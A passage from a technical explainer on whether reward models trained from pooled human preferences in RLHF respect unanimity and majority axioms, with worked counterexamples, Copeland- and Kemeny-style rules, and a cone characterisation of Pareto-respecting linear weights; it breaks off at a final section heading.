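For other losses, the proof adjusts the size of the groups and the direction of the shift. With the hinge loss and three quarters of the voters in the larger group, the optimal weights on the original three candidates are exactly $(1, 0)$, and the same copies reverse the unanimous preference. A few losses that meet the theorem's conditions, such as $(x - 1)^2$, favor the wrong order even with a single voter and two candidates, which is enough for a counterexample.

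The published proof has an error in the larger group's weights. Ge and colleagues give these weights as $(1, 1)$ and list the reward of $c'$ as $(1 - \delta)\varepsilon$. The correct reward is $-(1 - \delta)\varepsilon$, which puts $c'$ below $c$, so these weights don't produce the ballot needed for the proof. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* notes in a footnote that the proof contains an incorrect weight vector and can be corrected. Using the weights $(1, 2/\delta)$ corrects it, because they give $c'$ a reward of $\varepsilon$ and leave the other candidates in the stated order. When $\delta = 0.5$, these are the weights $(1, 4)$ in the table. The rest of the proof depends only on the ballots, so the theorem still holds.

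### Disagreement limits the size of the weights

Hollender and Kraiczy explain the reversal with a one-voter example. In a version with specific numbers, the voter's weights are $(0.5, 1)$, and the candidates are $a = (1, 0)$, $b = (0, 0)$ and $c = (-0.1, 0.1)$. The voter's rewards are 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so the ballot is $a \succ c \succ b$.

With no limit on the weights, training doesn't reverse any of the voter's preferences. Multiplying the voter's own weights by 1,000 brings the loss almost to zero, while any weights that reverse a pair have a loss of at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, from that pair alone.

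Now suppose the weight vector must have length one. The feature-difference vectors for the two comparisons that involve $a$ are long and point mostly along the first feature, while the one for $c$ and $b$ is short. The table shows the Bradley–Terry loss for the voter's own weights, scaled to length one, and for the weights of that length that minimize the loss.

| Weights | Loss on the two pairs with $a$ | Loss on $c$ and $b$ | Total |
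|---|---|---|---|
| Voter's own, (0.447, 0.894) | 1.01 | 0.67 | 1.68 |
| Best of length one, (0.998, 0.055) | 0.60 | 0.74 | 1.34 |

The best weights give $c$ a reward of −0.09 and so rank it below $b$, although the only voter prefers $c$ to $b$. These weights lose 0.07 on that pair but gain 0.40 on the other two.

Hollender and Kraiczy call the limit a budget. The six-candidate example has no budget, but disagreement among voters has a similar effect. When two thirds of the voters prefer one candidate and a third prefer the other, the loss on that pair is lowest at a reward gap of 0.69. At a gap of 3 the average loss is 1.05, which is worse than the 0.69 of a tie, because the minority's penalty grows with the gap. Disputed comparisons therefore limit how far the weights can grow in the directions of those comparisons. If those directions span the whole feature space, the weights can't grow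 without limit in any direction, and training can't satisfy the unanimous comparison by scaling up all the weights.

A comparison affects the fitted weights more when its two feature vectors are further apart and when it occurs more often. In Bradley–Terry training, each answer moves the weights along the difference between the two feature vectors, in proportion to the length of that difference and to the probability that the model still gives to the opposite answer. In the six-candidate example, the differences between the original candidates have lengths between 1 and 2.2, and each occurs four times in slightly different versions. The difference between $c'$ and $c$ has length 0.11 and occurs once. Putting $c'$ above $c$ would require the second weight to be more than twice the first, but the other comparisons are best fit by a second weight close to zero. The unanimous comparison would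 have to count about 4.3 times as much for $c'$ to tie with $c$.

Halpern and colleagues give a similar account. Fitting a reward to a comparison favors both the right order and a wide margin. When rewards are free, one pair's margin can be adjusted without forcing a change in unrelated pairs. When rewards share weights, widening the margin on a popular direction may produce the wrong order on an unpopular one.

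### Three candidates are safe, and a fourth is not

With two features, PO can fail for three candidates only if their feature vectors lie on a line. The candidates' order depends on two gaps in reward, and if they aren't on a line, two weights can produce any two gaps. The linear reward can therefore match the best rewards fitted without the linear constraint, and those rank the candidates by Borda count, which satisfies PO. Hollender and Kraiczy point this out for complete rankings and any finite optimum. The same reasoning covers $d + 1$ candidates in general position when there are $d$ features.

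In the plane, the rewards of three candidates determine the reward of a fourth. Hollender and Kraiczy show that this constraint is enough for a violation, by copying one candidate instead of three. In a version of their construction with round numbers, the candidates are $s = (0, 0)$, its copy $s' = (0.01, 0.01)$, $t = (1, -4)$ and $u = (6, -8)$. Two voters care only about the first feature and rank $u \succ t \succ s' \succ s$. A third voter cares only about the second feature and ranks $s' \succ s \succ t \succ u$. All three prefer $s'$ to $s$.

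The Bradley–Terry optimum is about $(-0.04, -0.14)$. Both weights are negative, although no voter has a negative weight on either feature. A candidate that scores higher than another on both features therefore always gets a lower reward. If the features measured how well a response follows two written principles, this reward model would give a lower reward to a response that follows both principles better.

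The weights are negative because training fits the sizes of the gaps between rewards. If $s$ has reward zero, the loss is lowest when $t$ and $u$ have rewards of about 0.51 and 0.87, so $t$'s lead over $s$ should be about 59% of $u$'s. A weight on the first feature alone would make this ratio 17%, since $t$ has 1 unit and $u$ has 6. A negative weight on the second feature alone would make it 50%. Training raises it from 50% to 59% by adding a small negative weight on the first feature, which lowers $u$'s reward more than $t$'s. The fitted reward gives the majority's ranking, $u \succ t \succ s$, but its weight on the first feature, the only one the majority cares about, has the wrong sign.

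In RLHF, annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so a linear reward needs to fit only the reward differences within each prompt. Four responses to a prompt have three independent differences, so a linear reward on 768 features can fit arbitrary differences for at most 256 such prompts. The experiment on the Habermas Machine data pooled 500 questions with four answers each, which gives 1,500 differences. At that size, the Borda argument no longer guarantees PO, though PO may still hold.

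### How serious the reversal is

The theorem shows that for each loss some arrangement of candidates and voters produces a violation, but not how common such arrangements are. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they weren't trying to outperform existing methods. Their example has two almost perfectly opposed groups and a unanimous pair that differs in a direction along which the other pairs hardly differ. Real annotators don't divide so neatly, and real embeddings have many more directions. On the Habermas Machine data, *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* found that a fitted Bradley–Terry reward reversed about 2% of the unanimous pairs. Those voters didn't have to be linear, so that rate isn't a direct test of the theorem.

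Halpern and colleagues don't expect perfect unanimity to be common either, but they think PO is worth studying because a rule that violates it goes against the strongest consensus voters can express.

A small reversal between two nearly identical candidates can be much larger for other responses, because the fitted weights apply to every response, including ones that nobody compared. In the six-candidate example, the gap between $c$ and $c'$ is only 0.04, so the model gives the wrong answer a probability of just 51%. A new response at $(-1, 0.5)$ lies in the same direction from $c$ as $c'$ does, but ten times as far away. Both groups would prefer it to $c$, by a reward of 1 to 0, but its fitted reward is −0.38, lower than the 0 for $c$.

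The last step of RLHF can magnify such gaps. In the idealized version that Halpern and colleagues analyze, this step multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets how much weight it gets. If $\beta$ is 18, the odds of $c$ against $c'$ roughly double, while the odds of $c$ against the new response rise about a thousandfold.

The budget explanation suggests either using a more flexible reward, which could fit more gaps independently, or spreading the comparisons more evenly over directions and lengths. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that PO can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network. They also prove that perfectly balanced comparisons restore PO for linear rewards under mild conditions.

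## Copeland's and Kemeny's rules when only some rankings are allowed

Standard training can reverse a unanimous preference because the penalties from outvoted voters limit the size of the weights. One possible remedy is a loss that counts only majority votes, which leaves those penalties out. Ge and colleagues show that this loss satisfies PMC, but they also prove that no rule with a linear output can satisfy PO if it uses only majority votes. To satisfy both axioms, they adapt Copeland's rule, which ranks candidates by their number of head-to-head wins.

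### A loss that counts only majorities

A majority-only rule uses nothing except the winner of each pairwise vote, so a vote of 51 to 49 has the same effect as a vote of 100 to 0. Ge and colleagues turn reward training into such a rule by choosing the $\theta$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{(a,b)\,:\ \text{a majority prefers } a \text{ to } b} \ell\big(r_\theta(b) - r_\theta(a)\big).$$

Developers already do something close to this. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments reduce the labels on each comparison to a majority vote before training and treat disagreement among the labels as noise. If each candidate can be given any reward, Bradley–Terry training on one majority label per pair gives Copeland's rule, because it ranks candidates by Borda count, which for those labels is each candidate's number of wins. If rewards must be linear in the features, the same training minimizes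 the loss above.

Ge and colleagues show in Theorem 3.6 that this rule satisfies PMC for any loss, convex or not, that never decreases and that penalizes some gap less than a tie. Suppose some weights produce the majority ranking without ties. Multiplying them by ever larger numbers widens every gap in the majority's favor, so every penalty approaches its lowest value. Any other ranking reverses at least one majority preference, and that pair alone is penalized at least as much as a tie, so only the majority ranking can be optimal.

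In the six-candidate example from the previous section, standard training put $c$ above $c'$ although everyone preferred $c'$. The majority loss in this example depends only on the larger group's ballot. At the weights $(100, 400)$, a hundred times that group's own, the smallest gap between rewards is 10 and the total Bradley–Terry loss is about 0.0001. Any weights that put $c$ above $c'$ have a loss of at least 0.69, so minimizing the majority loss puts $c'$ first of the two. The majority loss respects unanimity whenever the majority ranking is feasible, because that ranking agrees with every unanimous preference.

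If every ranking is allowed, Copeland's rule satisfies PO even when no majority ranking exists. When all voters prefer $a$ to $b$, candidate $a$ beats $b$ and everyone $b$ beats, so $a$ has more wins than $b$.

If a majority-only rule with a linear output satisfied PO, it would also satisfy PMC. Suppose a profile has a feasible majority ranking. A majority-only rule must return the same output for this profile as for one in which every voter submits that ranking, and PO requires the output for the unanimous profile to be that ranking.

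### Why majority votes are not enough

Ge and colleagues' Theorem 3.7 shows that every majority-only rule with a linear output fails PO. The proof uses nine candidates with four features each. Candidates $c_i^+$ and $c_i^-$ have the values 1 and −1 respectively on feature $i$ and zero on the others, and $c^*$ is at $(1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5)$. No weights can put $c^*$ first, for the same reason as with $a^*$ in the seven-candidate profile.

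Each of the five voters ranks a favorite plus candidate first, $c^*$ second, and the other three plus candidates next, followed by the minus candidates in the reverse order. Weights of 10, 3, 2 and 1 produce such a ballot because they give $c^*$ a reward of 3.2, just above 3.

In pairwise majority votes, $c^*$ beats every other candidate, and every plus candidate beats every minus candidate. Among the plus candidates, $c_1^+$ beats $c_2^+$ and $c_3^+$, $c_2^+$ beats $c_3^+$ and $c_4^+$, $c_3^+$ beats $c_4^+$, and $c_4^+$ beats $c_1^+$. The minus candidates have the opposite results among themselves.

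A majority-only rule must pick a ranking from this information, and that ranking must place some candidate above $c^*$. If that candidate is a minus candidate, the rule violates PO, because every voter prefers $c^*$ to every minus candidate. If it is a plus candidate, the table lists five ballots that produce the same majorities but never put that candidate first. The entry 2134 stands for a ballot that begins $c_2^+ \succ c^* \succ c_1^+ \succ c_3^+ \succ c_4^+$.

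| Plus candidate that the rule ranks above $c^*$ | Five ballots on which it is nobody's favorite |
|---|---|
| $c_1^+$ | 2134, 3124, 3241, 4123, 4123 |
| $c_2^+$ | 1234, 1234, 3241, 3241, 4123 |
| $c_3^+$ | 1234, 1234, 2341, 2341, 4123 |
| $c_4^+$ | 1234, 1234, 2413, 2413, 3412 |

Since $c^*$ is second on every ballot, all five voters in that row prefer it to the candidate the rule placed above it. A different choice of output would not avoid this, because all four profiles have the same majorities and so lead to the same output.

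This instance has no majority ranking, because $c_1^+$, $c_2^+$, $c_3^+$ and $c_4^+$ form a cycle, although Ge and colleagues describe it as having one that isn't feasible. The theorem doesn't depend on the cycle. Suppose every voter ranks their favorite first, then $c^*$, then the remaining plus candidates in numerical order. If no candidate is the favorite of more than two voters, each plus candidate beats all those with higher numbers, because only the voters who favor a candidate rank it out of order. The majority ranking then starts $c^* \succ c_1^+ \succ c_2^+ \succ c_3^+ \succ c_4^+$. Whichever plus candidate the rule puts above $c^*$, the five voters' favorites could have been divided two, two and one among the other three.

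This version also shows why the proof needs a fourth feature. With three plus candidates and ballots of this shape, omitting one would leave only two candidates to top five ballots, so one of them would top at least three and beat $c^*$.

### Copeland's rule, one position at a time

In 1951, the mathematician Arthur Copeland proposed ranking candidates by their number of pairwise wins. With linear rewards, that ranking may not be feasible. Ge and colleagues therefore use a rule they call *leximax Copeland*, which fills the positions from the top down and gives each one to the candidate with the most wins among those that can feasibly take it. This rule fails PO because it uses only majorities. In the cycle-free version of the nine-candidate instance, it can't put $c^*$ first, so it always puts $c_1^+$ first, even if all five voters prefer $c^*$ to $c_1^+$.

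Their remedy is to add every unanimous preference as a constraint. The result is *leximax Copeland subject to PO*, or LCPO. It works as follows:

1. Count each candidate's pairwise wins and list all pairs on which the voters are unanimous.
2. Take the unplaced candidates in order of their wins. For each, use a linear program to look for weights that put it in the next open position, keep the positions already filled, and respect every unanimous preference.
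3. Give the position to the first candidate for which such weights exist, and repeat until the ranking is complete.

The linear program is the feasibility program from the section on majority rankings, applied to a partial list of comparisons. When the rule has placed $c_1, \dots, c_k$ and is testing $c$, the list contains $c_1 \succ c_2 \succ \dots \succ c_k \succ c$, $c \succ b$ for every other unplaced $b$, and all the unanimous preferences.

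If the voters' ballots are feasible, the rule can always place another candidate until all are ranked. At the start, any voter's own weights satisfy all the unanimous preferences. After each step, the weights that passed the last test also put some unplaced candidate next, if necessary after a tiny change to break a tie, so at least one candidate passes the next test.

Candidates often tie on number of wins, and Ge and colleagues allow any method of breaking these ties. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a version that breaks them by comparing the sizes of the candidates' majorities, which requires more information than the original rule.

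In the seven-candidate instance whose majority ranking is infeasible, the middle candidate $a^*$ beats all six others. Candidate $c_1^+$ has five wins, $c_2^+$ has four, $c_3^+$ has three, and $c_3^-$, $c_2^-$ and $c_1^-$ have two, one and none. No weights rank $a^*$ first, so LCPO gives first place to $c_1^+$, which is feasible because voter 1 ranks it first. It puts $a^*$ second and the rest in order of their wins, which reproduces voter 1's ballot. Voters 2 and 3 both prefer $a^*$ to $c_1^+$, so the top of the ranking goes against a two-to-one majority.

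Some such reversal is unavoidable, since one of the six other candidates has to be above $a^*$. Voter 3, with weights $(2, 1, 10)$, cares mostly about the third feature, but this voter's weak preference for the first feature over the second determines which voter benefits. If those two weights were swapped, $c_2^+$ would beat $c_1^+$, and LCPO would return voter 2's ballot instead.

### Why the four guarantees hold

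Ge and colleagues prove that LCPO satisfies Pareto optimality, pairwise majority consistency, majority consistency and winner monotonicity. Pareto optimality holds because every linear program includes the unanimous preferences as constraints.

For PMC, suppose a majority ranking of $m$ candidates exists. Its top candidate has $m - 1$ wins, the next has $m - 2$, and so on, so the rule tests the candidates in that order. If the ranking is feasible, its weights pass every test at the first attempt. They also satisfy every unanimous preference, because a unanimous preference is also a majority preference.

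The rule satisfies majority consistency. A candidate that more than half the voters rank first beats every other candidate head-to-head, so the rule starts by testing whether that candidate can be ranked first. It can, because those voters' ballots rank it first, are feasible, and respect all unanimous preferences.

*Winner monotonicity* requires that if a candidate $a$ comes first in the output and one voter moves $a$ up, changing nothing else, then $a$ still comes first. This change can only add to $a$'s wins and reduce those of its rivals, so no new candidate gets tested ahead of $a$. No candidate was unanimously preferred to $a$, since $a$ came first, and preferences among the others stay the same. The list of unanimous preferences can therefore only grow, so candidates that failed the test for first place before the change will fail again. Any new unanimous preference puts $a$ above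 another candidate. The old output already ranks $a$ above all the others, so $a$ still passes.

LCPO also fails *separability*, another axiom that Ge and colleagues consider. It requires that if a rule gives the same ranking for two separate groups of voters, it also gives that ranking when their ballots are pooled. Ordinary Copeland fails this too, and the same counterexample works for both rules because its seven candidates have seven features and every ranking is feasible. In a group of five voters, $b$ beats $a$ by four votes to one but narrowly loses to $f$ and $g$, so $a$ has five wins and $b$ has four. In a group of three, $a$ beats everyone. With suitable tie-breaking, both groups produce the ranking from $a$ to $g$ in alphabetical order. Both rules count $b$'s narrow losses in the larger group as full losses, but pooling the ballots turns them into wins, so $b$ beats everyone and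 comes first.

### Kemeny's rule and a ring of preferences

Kemeny's rule counts individual disagreements instead of majority wins. For each ranking, it adds up the pairs that each voter orders the other way, and it returns the ranking with the smallest total. Ge and colleagues define *linear Kemeny* as the same rule restricted to feasible rankings. It minimizes a loss that adds 1 for every disagreement with a voter, however large the gap in reward. This loss isn't convex, so their impossibility theorem for loss-based rules doesn't apply.

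Linear Kemeny satisfies PMC. The majority ranking has the fewest disagreements on every pair, so no other ranking has a lower total. The rule also satisfies separability, because a ranking that minimizes the totals for two groups of voters also minimizes their sum, which is the total for the pooled voters. But linear Kemeny fails PO, which ordinary Kemeny satisfies.

The counterexample has seven features, 20 candidates and six voters. Its candidates fall into seven small groups, and the groups differ so much in scale that all six voters rank every member of one group above every member of the next. What matters is the order within each group, which depends on the weights of two features:

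- Candidates 1 and 2 are in order if $\theta_1 > \theta_2$.
- The next five groups contain three candidates each. They are in order if $\theta_2 > \theta_3$, $\theta_3 > \theta_4$, and so on up to $\theta_6 > \theta_7$.
- The last group also contains three candidates and is in order if $\theta_7 > \theta_1$.

These conditions form a cycle, so no weight vector can satisfy all of them. Each of the six voters breaks the cycle at a different group of three, so all six prefer candidate 1 to candidate 2, and five of the six support the order within each group.

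The output has to break the ring somewhere. Reversing a group of three changes three pairs, and the number of disagreeing voters on each rises from one to five, which adds 12 disagreements to the total. Reversing candidates 1 and 2 changes one pair, where the number of disagreeing voters rises from zero to six. Linear Kemeny chooses the reversal that adds fewer disagreements, for a total of 24 instead of 30. It ranks candidate 2 first even though all six voters rank candidate 1 first, so it violates majority consistency as well as PO.

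As with the Bradley–Terry loss, more frequent comparisons outweigh the unanimous pair. Linear Kemeny does not depend on the lengths of the feature differences, but each group of three still contributes three comparisons in the same direction.

Adding unanimous preferences as constraints restores PO but violates separability. If candidate 1 must rank above candidate 2, the rule has to reverse a group of three. All six voters' ballots then tie for the best ranking. Suppose the rule returns the ballot of voter 1, who reverses the group that depends on $\theta_2$ and $\theta_3$. Ge and colleagues add three more voters, two with that same ballot and one who instead breaks the ring at candidates 1 and 2. For these three voters alone, the rule also returns voter 1's ballot.

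When all nine vote together, one of them prefers candidate 2 to candidate 1, so the constraint disappears. Reversing candidates 1 and 2 now gives 32 disagreements in total, while voter 1's ballot gives 34. The rule therefore puts candidate 2 first, although eight of the nine voters rank candidate 1 first.

*Leximax plurality* fills positions as leximax Copeland does, but it orders candidates by how many voters rank them first. The candidate with the most first places can always come first, because it tops at least one feasible ballot. The rule satisfies majority consistency, winner monotonicity and separability. But because it ignores everything below first place, it fails the two main axioms even when every ranking is feasible. If a single voter ranks $a \succ b \succ c$, then $b$ and $c$ tie with no first places, and a fixed tie-break can put $c$ above $b$. If two voters rank $a \succ b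 \succ c$, two rank $c \succ b \succ a$ and one ranks $b \succ a \succ c$, then a majority prefers $b$ to each rival, but $b$ comes last.

The table compares the rules, assuming feasible ballots and a fixed way of breaking ties. Both versions of linear Kemeny satisfy winner monotonicity because moving the winner up a ballot reduces that ballot's disagreement with the current output at least as much as with any other ranking.

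| Rule | PO | PMC | Majority consistency | Winner monotonicity | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leximax Copeland | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| LCPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Linear Kemeny | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Linear Kemeny subject to PO | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Leximax plurality | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Ge and colleagues leave open which other combinations of axioms are possible.

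Restricting Kemeny's rule to feasible rankings can make it easier to compute. *Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores* (Faliszewski, Sornat and colleagues, 2025) notes that ordinary Kemeny is NP-hard even with four voters. It also discusses a closely related model in which voters and candidates are points in space and voters prefer nearby candidates. For a fixed number of dimensions, the number of possible rankings grows only polynomially with the number of candidates, so a computer can check them all. The same holds for linear rewards, but the hundreds of features in a text embedding make such a search impossible in practice.

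### Using LCPO on real preference data

For each pair of candidates, LCPO requires only the majority's preference and whether that preference is unanimous, so it doesn't need complete rankings. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating this information from a sample of voters, or fitting weights to each voter's comparisons and using those weights to fill in the rest of that voter's ranking.

Sampling voters is a more reliable way to detect a majority than to detect unanimity. If 30 randomly chosen people all prefer $a$ to $b$, as much as a tenth of the population could still disagree, at the 95% confidence level. When the voters are a few written principles, as in Hollender and Kraiczy's setting, developers can check for unanimity by applying every principle to the pair.

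With large groups of people, the bigger problem is that PO does not protect against near-unanimous opposition. Suppose 1,001 voters face the version of the nine-candidate instance without a cycle. Of these, 400 rank $c_2^+$ first, 400 rank $c_3^+$ first, 200 rank $c_4^+$ first, and one ranks $c_1^+$ first. The majority ranking is the same as before. LCPO can't put $c^*$ first, so it tests $c_1^+$, which now passes because one voter ranks it first. The rule therefore puts $c_1^+$ above $c^*$, although 1,000 voters prefer $c^*$. Without that one voter, LCPO would have put $c_2^+$ first, and only 601 of the 1,001 voters prefer $c^*$ to $c_2^+$.

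Requiring the output to respect every 90% majority would prevent this outcome, but sometimes no ranking can do so. Suppose 12 voters each rank 12 candidates in a different rotation of the same circular order. Then for each candidate, 11 of the 12 voters prefer it to the next one around the circle, and no ranking can respect all of these majorities. Unanimous preferences can't conflict like this, because every ballot satisfies all of them.

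LCPO also assumes that ballots are feasible. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* points out that the rule can't fill even the first position if no weight vector satisfies all the unanimous preferences. For example, if length is the only feature and everyone prefers a medium answer to both a short and a long one, every test for first place fails and the rule returns nothing. For such cases, the paper proposes a single linear program that always has a solution. Fully checking the feasibility assumption requires complete rankings. If the ballots are infeasible but some weights satisfy the unanimous preferences, LCPO still runs and satisfies PO and PMC, but it can fail majority consistency because the majority's favorite may be a candidate that no linear reward can put first.

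In the worst case, LCPO tests every unplaced candidate for every position, which takes $m(m+1)/2$ linear programs for $m$ candidates. With the 2,000 candidates in each Habermas Machine trial, that is about two million.

Ties are another difficulty in those trials. Each statement competes only with the three others on the same question, so it has at most three wins, and hundreds of statements from different questions have the same number. The tie-break then determines which questions the rule handles first, and early placements restrict the weights available for later ones. The problem doesn't arise in Ge and colleagues' model, where every voter ranks the whole list.

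Hollender and Kraiczy contrast LCPO's combinatorial approach with the loss minimization that current training pipelines use. LCPO determines an order but not the sizes of the gaps between rewards, which the last step of RLHF depends on. Many weight vectors produce the same order, and LCPO does not specify which one to use.

In the seven-candidate instance, the weights $(10, 2, 1)$ and $(100, 2, 1)$ both produce LCPO's output and pass all its tests. Now suppose the language model generates two new responses, one with features $(-1, 3, 5)$ and one with all features zero. All three voters prefer the first, giving it rewards of 1, 33 and 51, against 0 for the second. The weights $(10, 2, 1)$ also rank the first response higher, but the weights $(100, 2, 1)$ rank it lower, with a reward of −89. LCPO's guarantees apply only to the original seven candidates, so they don't favor either set of weights.

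## Unanimity and majority over every possible response

A reward can match every unanimous preference in the training data and still reverse one that involves a new response. Suppose one voter has weights $(1, 0)$ and another has $(0, 1)$, so each cares about a single feature. The training list contains $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the trained weights are $\theta = (1, -0.1)$.

| Candidate | Features | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Trained reward |
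|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $b$ | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| $c$ | (2, 0.1) | 2 | 0.1 | 1.99 |
| New response | (0.05, 1) | 0.05 | 1 | −0.05 |

Both voters prefer $b$ and $c$ to $a$, but they disagree about $b$ and $c$. The trained weights put both $b$ and $c$ above $a$, so they satisfy PO on this list. They also reproduce voter 1's ballot. Both voters prefer the new response to $a$, but the weights give it a lower reward than $a$. The negative weight on the second feature doesn't cause a PO violation on the training list because $b$ and $c$ both score much higher than $a$ on the first feature.

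The weights $(100, 2, 1)$ in the previous section had the same defect, although they passed all of LCPO's tests. Since the last step of RLHF scores new responses, Hollender and Kraiczy restate PO and PMC as whole-space axioms, which apply to every possible pair of feature vectors, including pairs absent from the data.

### Comparisons as directions

A linear voter with weights $v$ prefers $b$ to $a$ when $\langle v, x_b - x_a \rangle$ is positive. Multiplying the difference $x_b - x_a$ by a positive number doesn't change the sign, so the voter's preference depends only on the *comparison direction*, which is the difference scaled to length one. Each voter prefers half of all directions, those within 90 degrees of $v$.

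A voter's answer to one comparison therefore settles infinitely many others. For example, a voter who prefers $(0.05, 1)$ to $(0, 0)$ must also prefer $(3.05, 8)$ to $(3, 7)$. Hollender and Kraiczy note that a voter who prefers two directions also prefers any sum of positive multiples of them, so a few answers can determine a voter's preferences over a range of directions.

The two axioms then become conditions on the weight vector:

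- *Whole-space PO*: if $\langle v_i, x \rangle > 0$ for every voter $i$, then $\langle \theta, x \rangle > 0$.
- *Whole-space PMC*: if some $\theta$ satisfies $\langle \theta, x \rangle > 0$ for every direction $x$ that more than half the voters prefer, the rule must return such a $\theta$.

Weights that satisfy whole-space PO also satisfy PO on every list of candidates, because each unanimous pair on a list gives a unanimous direction. The converse is false, as the first example shows. Whole-space PO may be stricter than practice requires, since some directions may not correspond to any two texts that a language model would write, but one geometric condition describes exactly which weights satisfy it.

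### The cone of acceptable weights

Suppose the voters agree on at least one direction. Then $\theta$ satisfies whole-space PO exactly when it is not zero and

$$\theta = \lambda_1 v_1 + \lambda_2 v_2 + \dots + \lambda_n v_n \quad \text{with every } \lambda_i \geq 0.$$

The vectors of this form make up the cone that the voters' weight vectors generate. Every nonzero $\theta$ in the cone satisfies PO because $\langle \theta, x \rangle$ is the sum of the terms $\lambda_i \langle v_i, x \rangle$. If every voter prefers $x$, none of these terms is negative, and at least one is positive because $\theta$ isn't zero.

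The other half of the proof uses Farkas' lemma, a 1902 theorem on linear inequalities closely related to Gordan's. If $\theta$ is outside the cone, the lemma gives a vector $y$ with $\langle v_i, y \rangle \geq 0$ for every voter but $\langle \theta, y \rangle < 0$. This violates PO unless some voters are indifferent about $y$. To remove any indifference, we add $\varepsilon x_0$ to $y$, where $x_0$ is a direction that every voter prefers and $\varepsilon > 0$ is small enough to keep the reward under $\theta$ negative. Every voter strictly prefers $y + \varepsilon x_0$, so any $\theta$ outside the cone violates PO. The choice $\theta = 0$ also violates PO because it ties $x_0$ with its opposite.

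In the first example, the cone consists of all weight vectors with no negative entry. The weights $(1, -0.1)$ are just outside it.

If there is no direction on which all the voters agree, every $\theta$ satisfies PO. By Gordan's theorem, this happens exactly when some nonnegative combination of the voters' weight vectors, with coefficients not all zero, equals zero. The simplest case is two voters with opposite weight vectors.

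The cone also shows that PO constrains $\theta$ only weakly when voters disagree. With two features and two voters whose weight vectors are 30 degrees apart, the voters agree on a 150-degree range of directions, and $\theta$ must lie in the 30-degree wedge between the vectors. If the vectors are 170 degrees apart, the voters agree on only a 10-degree range, and $\theta$ can be anywhere in a 170-degree wedge. Each voter's own weights are always in the cone, so PO permits a rule that copies one voter and ignores everyone else.

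The condition is much harder to satisfy with many features and few voters. Three written principles generate a cone with at most three dimensions. If the embedding has 768 features, almost every small change to a weight vector in the cone moves it outside the cone, and the new weights reverse some unanimous preference.

### Data that restores unanimity

Nobody observes the voters' weights, and standard training doesn't estimate them individually, so a developer can't use them to choose a point in the cone. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that ordinary loss minimization still finds such a point if the comparisons are perfectly balanced.

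In their ideal data, every direction occurs equally often, every difference has length one, and every voter answers every comparison. The total loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \int_{\langle v_i, x \rangle \geq 0} \ell\big(-\langle \theta, x \rangle\big)\, dx,$$

where the integral runs over the directions that voter $i$ prefers. The theorem says that any weights that minimize this loss satisfy whole-space PO, as long as at least two voters have different directions. The loss function $\ell$ must be convex, never decrease, have a lower bound, and have a positive slope at zero. The Bradley–Terry loss meets these conditions. It also meets the conditions of Ge and colleagues' impossibility theorem, so the same loss can violate PO on a badly arranged list and satisfy it on balanced data.

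The theorem requires two voters with different weights because the loss may have no minimum if everyone has the same weights, as in the earlier one-voter example.

The proof works by rotating $\theta$. Because the data are rotationally symmetric, a voter's loss depends only on the length of $\theta$ and its angle to that voter's weight vector. Hollender and Kraiczy show that, for a fixed length, a smaller angle gives a lower loss. They match the comparisons under the two weight vectors so that the reward gaps are equal in size. The closer vector does at least as well on every match, and on some it orders the responses correctly while the other orders them incorrectly by the same gap.

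Now suppose $\theta$ violates PO, so that every voter prefers some direction $x$ but $\langle \theta, x \rangle$ is negative. Rotating $\theta$ toward $x$ by a suitable amount, without changing its length, brings it closer to every voter at once. To find that amount, Hollender and Kraiczy set

$$\theta' = (1 + \delta)\,\theta + \varepsilon x$$

and choose $\varepsilon$ as a large enough multiple of $\delta$ that $\langle \theta', v_i \rangle > \langle \theta, v_i \rangle$ for every voter. They then choose $\delta$ so that $\theta'$ has the same length as $\theta$. Every voter's loss falls, so $\theta$ can't have been optimal. A separate step rules out $\theta = 0$, since moving from zero toward a unanimous direction lowers everyone's loss.

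In the first example, $\theta = (1, -0.1)$ has length 1.005. Rotating it to $(1.005, 0)$ increases its inner product with voter 1's weights from 1 to 1.005 and with voter 2's from −0.1 to 0. Balanced data would therefore never produce the original weights.

The rotation argument fails at its first step when the list is unbalanced. A voter's loss then depends on which comparisons the list contains, and weights closer to the voter's own can have a higher loss.

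### Unequal lengths

Covering every direction equally isn't enough if the differences have unequal lengths. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this with a counterexample that has two features and two groups of voters. The differences trace an ellipse, so their lengths depend on their direction. They completed the proof with GPT-6.

In a version with round numbers, two voters each have weights $(1, 1)$ and a third has $(-1, -0.9)$. All three prefer a response at $(-0.95, 1)$ to one at $(0, 0)$ by 0.05. The ellipse is twice as high as it is wide, so a comparison along the second feature has length 2 and one along the first has length 1.

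| Comparison lengths | Bradley–Terry weights | Order of the two responses |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | proportional to (0.9, 1) | same as the voters |
| Ellipse | about (0.47, 0.42) | reversed |

The best reward gap for a two-to-one split is 0.69 at any length, so a comparison of length 2 needs half as much weight as one of length 1 to reach it. Training therefore lowers the second weight relative to the first, which turns $\theta$ by about 7 degrees, past the edge of the cone at $(1, 1)$.

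The voters in this example are nearly opposed, so they agree on a range of only 3 degrees, and the ellipse reverses all of it. The published construction uses voters who are even closer to opposite, and its ellipse can be arbitrarily close to a circle. Making the lengths nearly equal therefore doesn't protect every set of voters, however small the difference. But as the ellipse approaches a circle, the construction needs voters who agree on less and less.

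Hollender and Kraiczy note that their theorem still holds when lengths vary, as long as they have the same bounded distribution in every direction and for every voter. Real comparisons may not meet this condition, because responses that differ in topic or tone may be further apart in the embedding than responses that differ only by one wrong step.

### The majority axiom on balanced data

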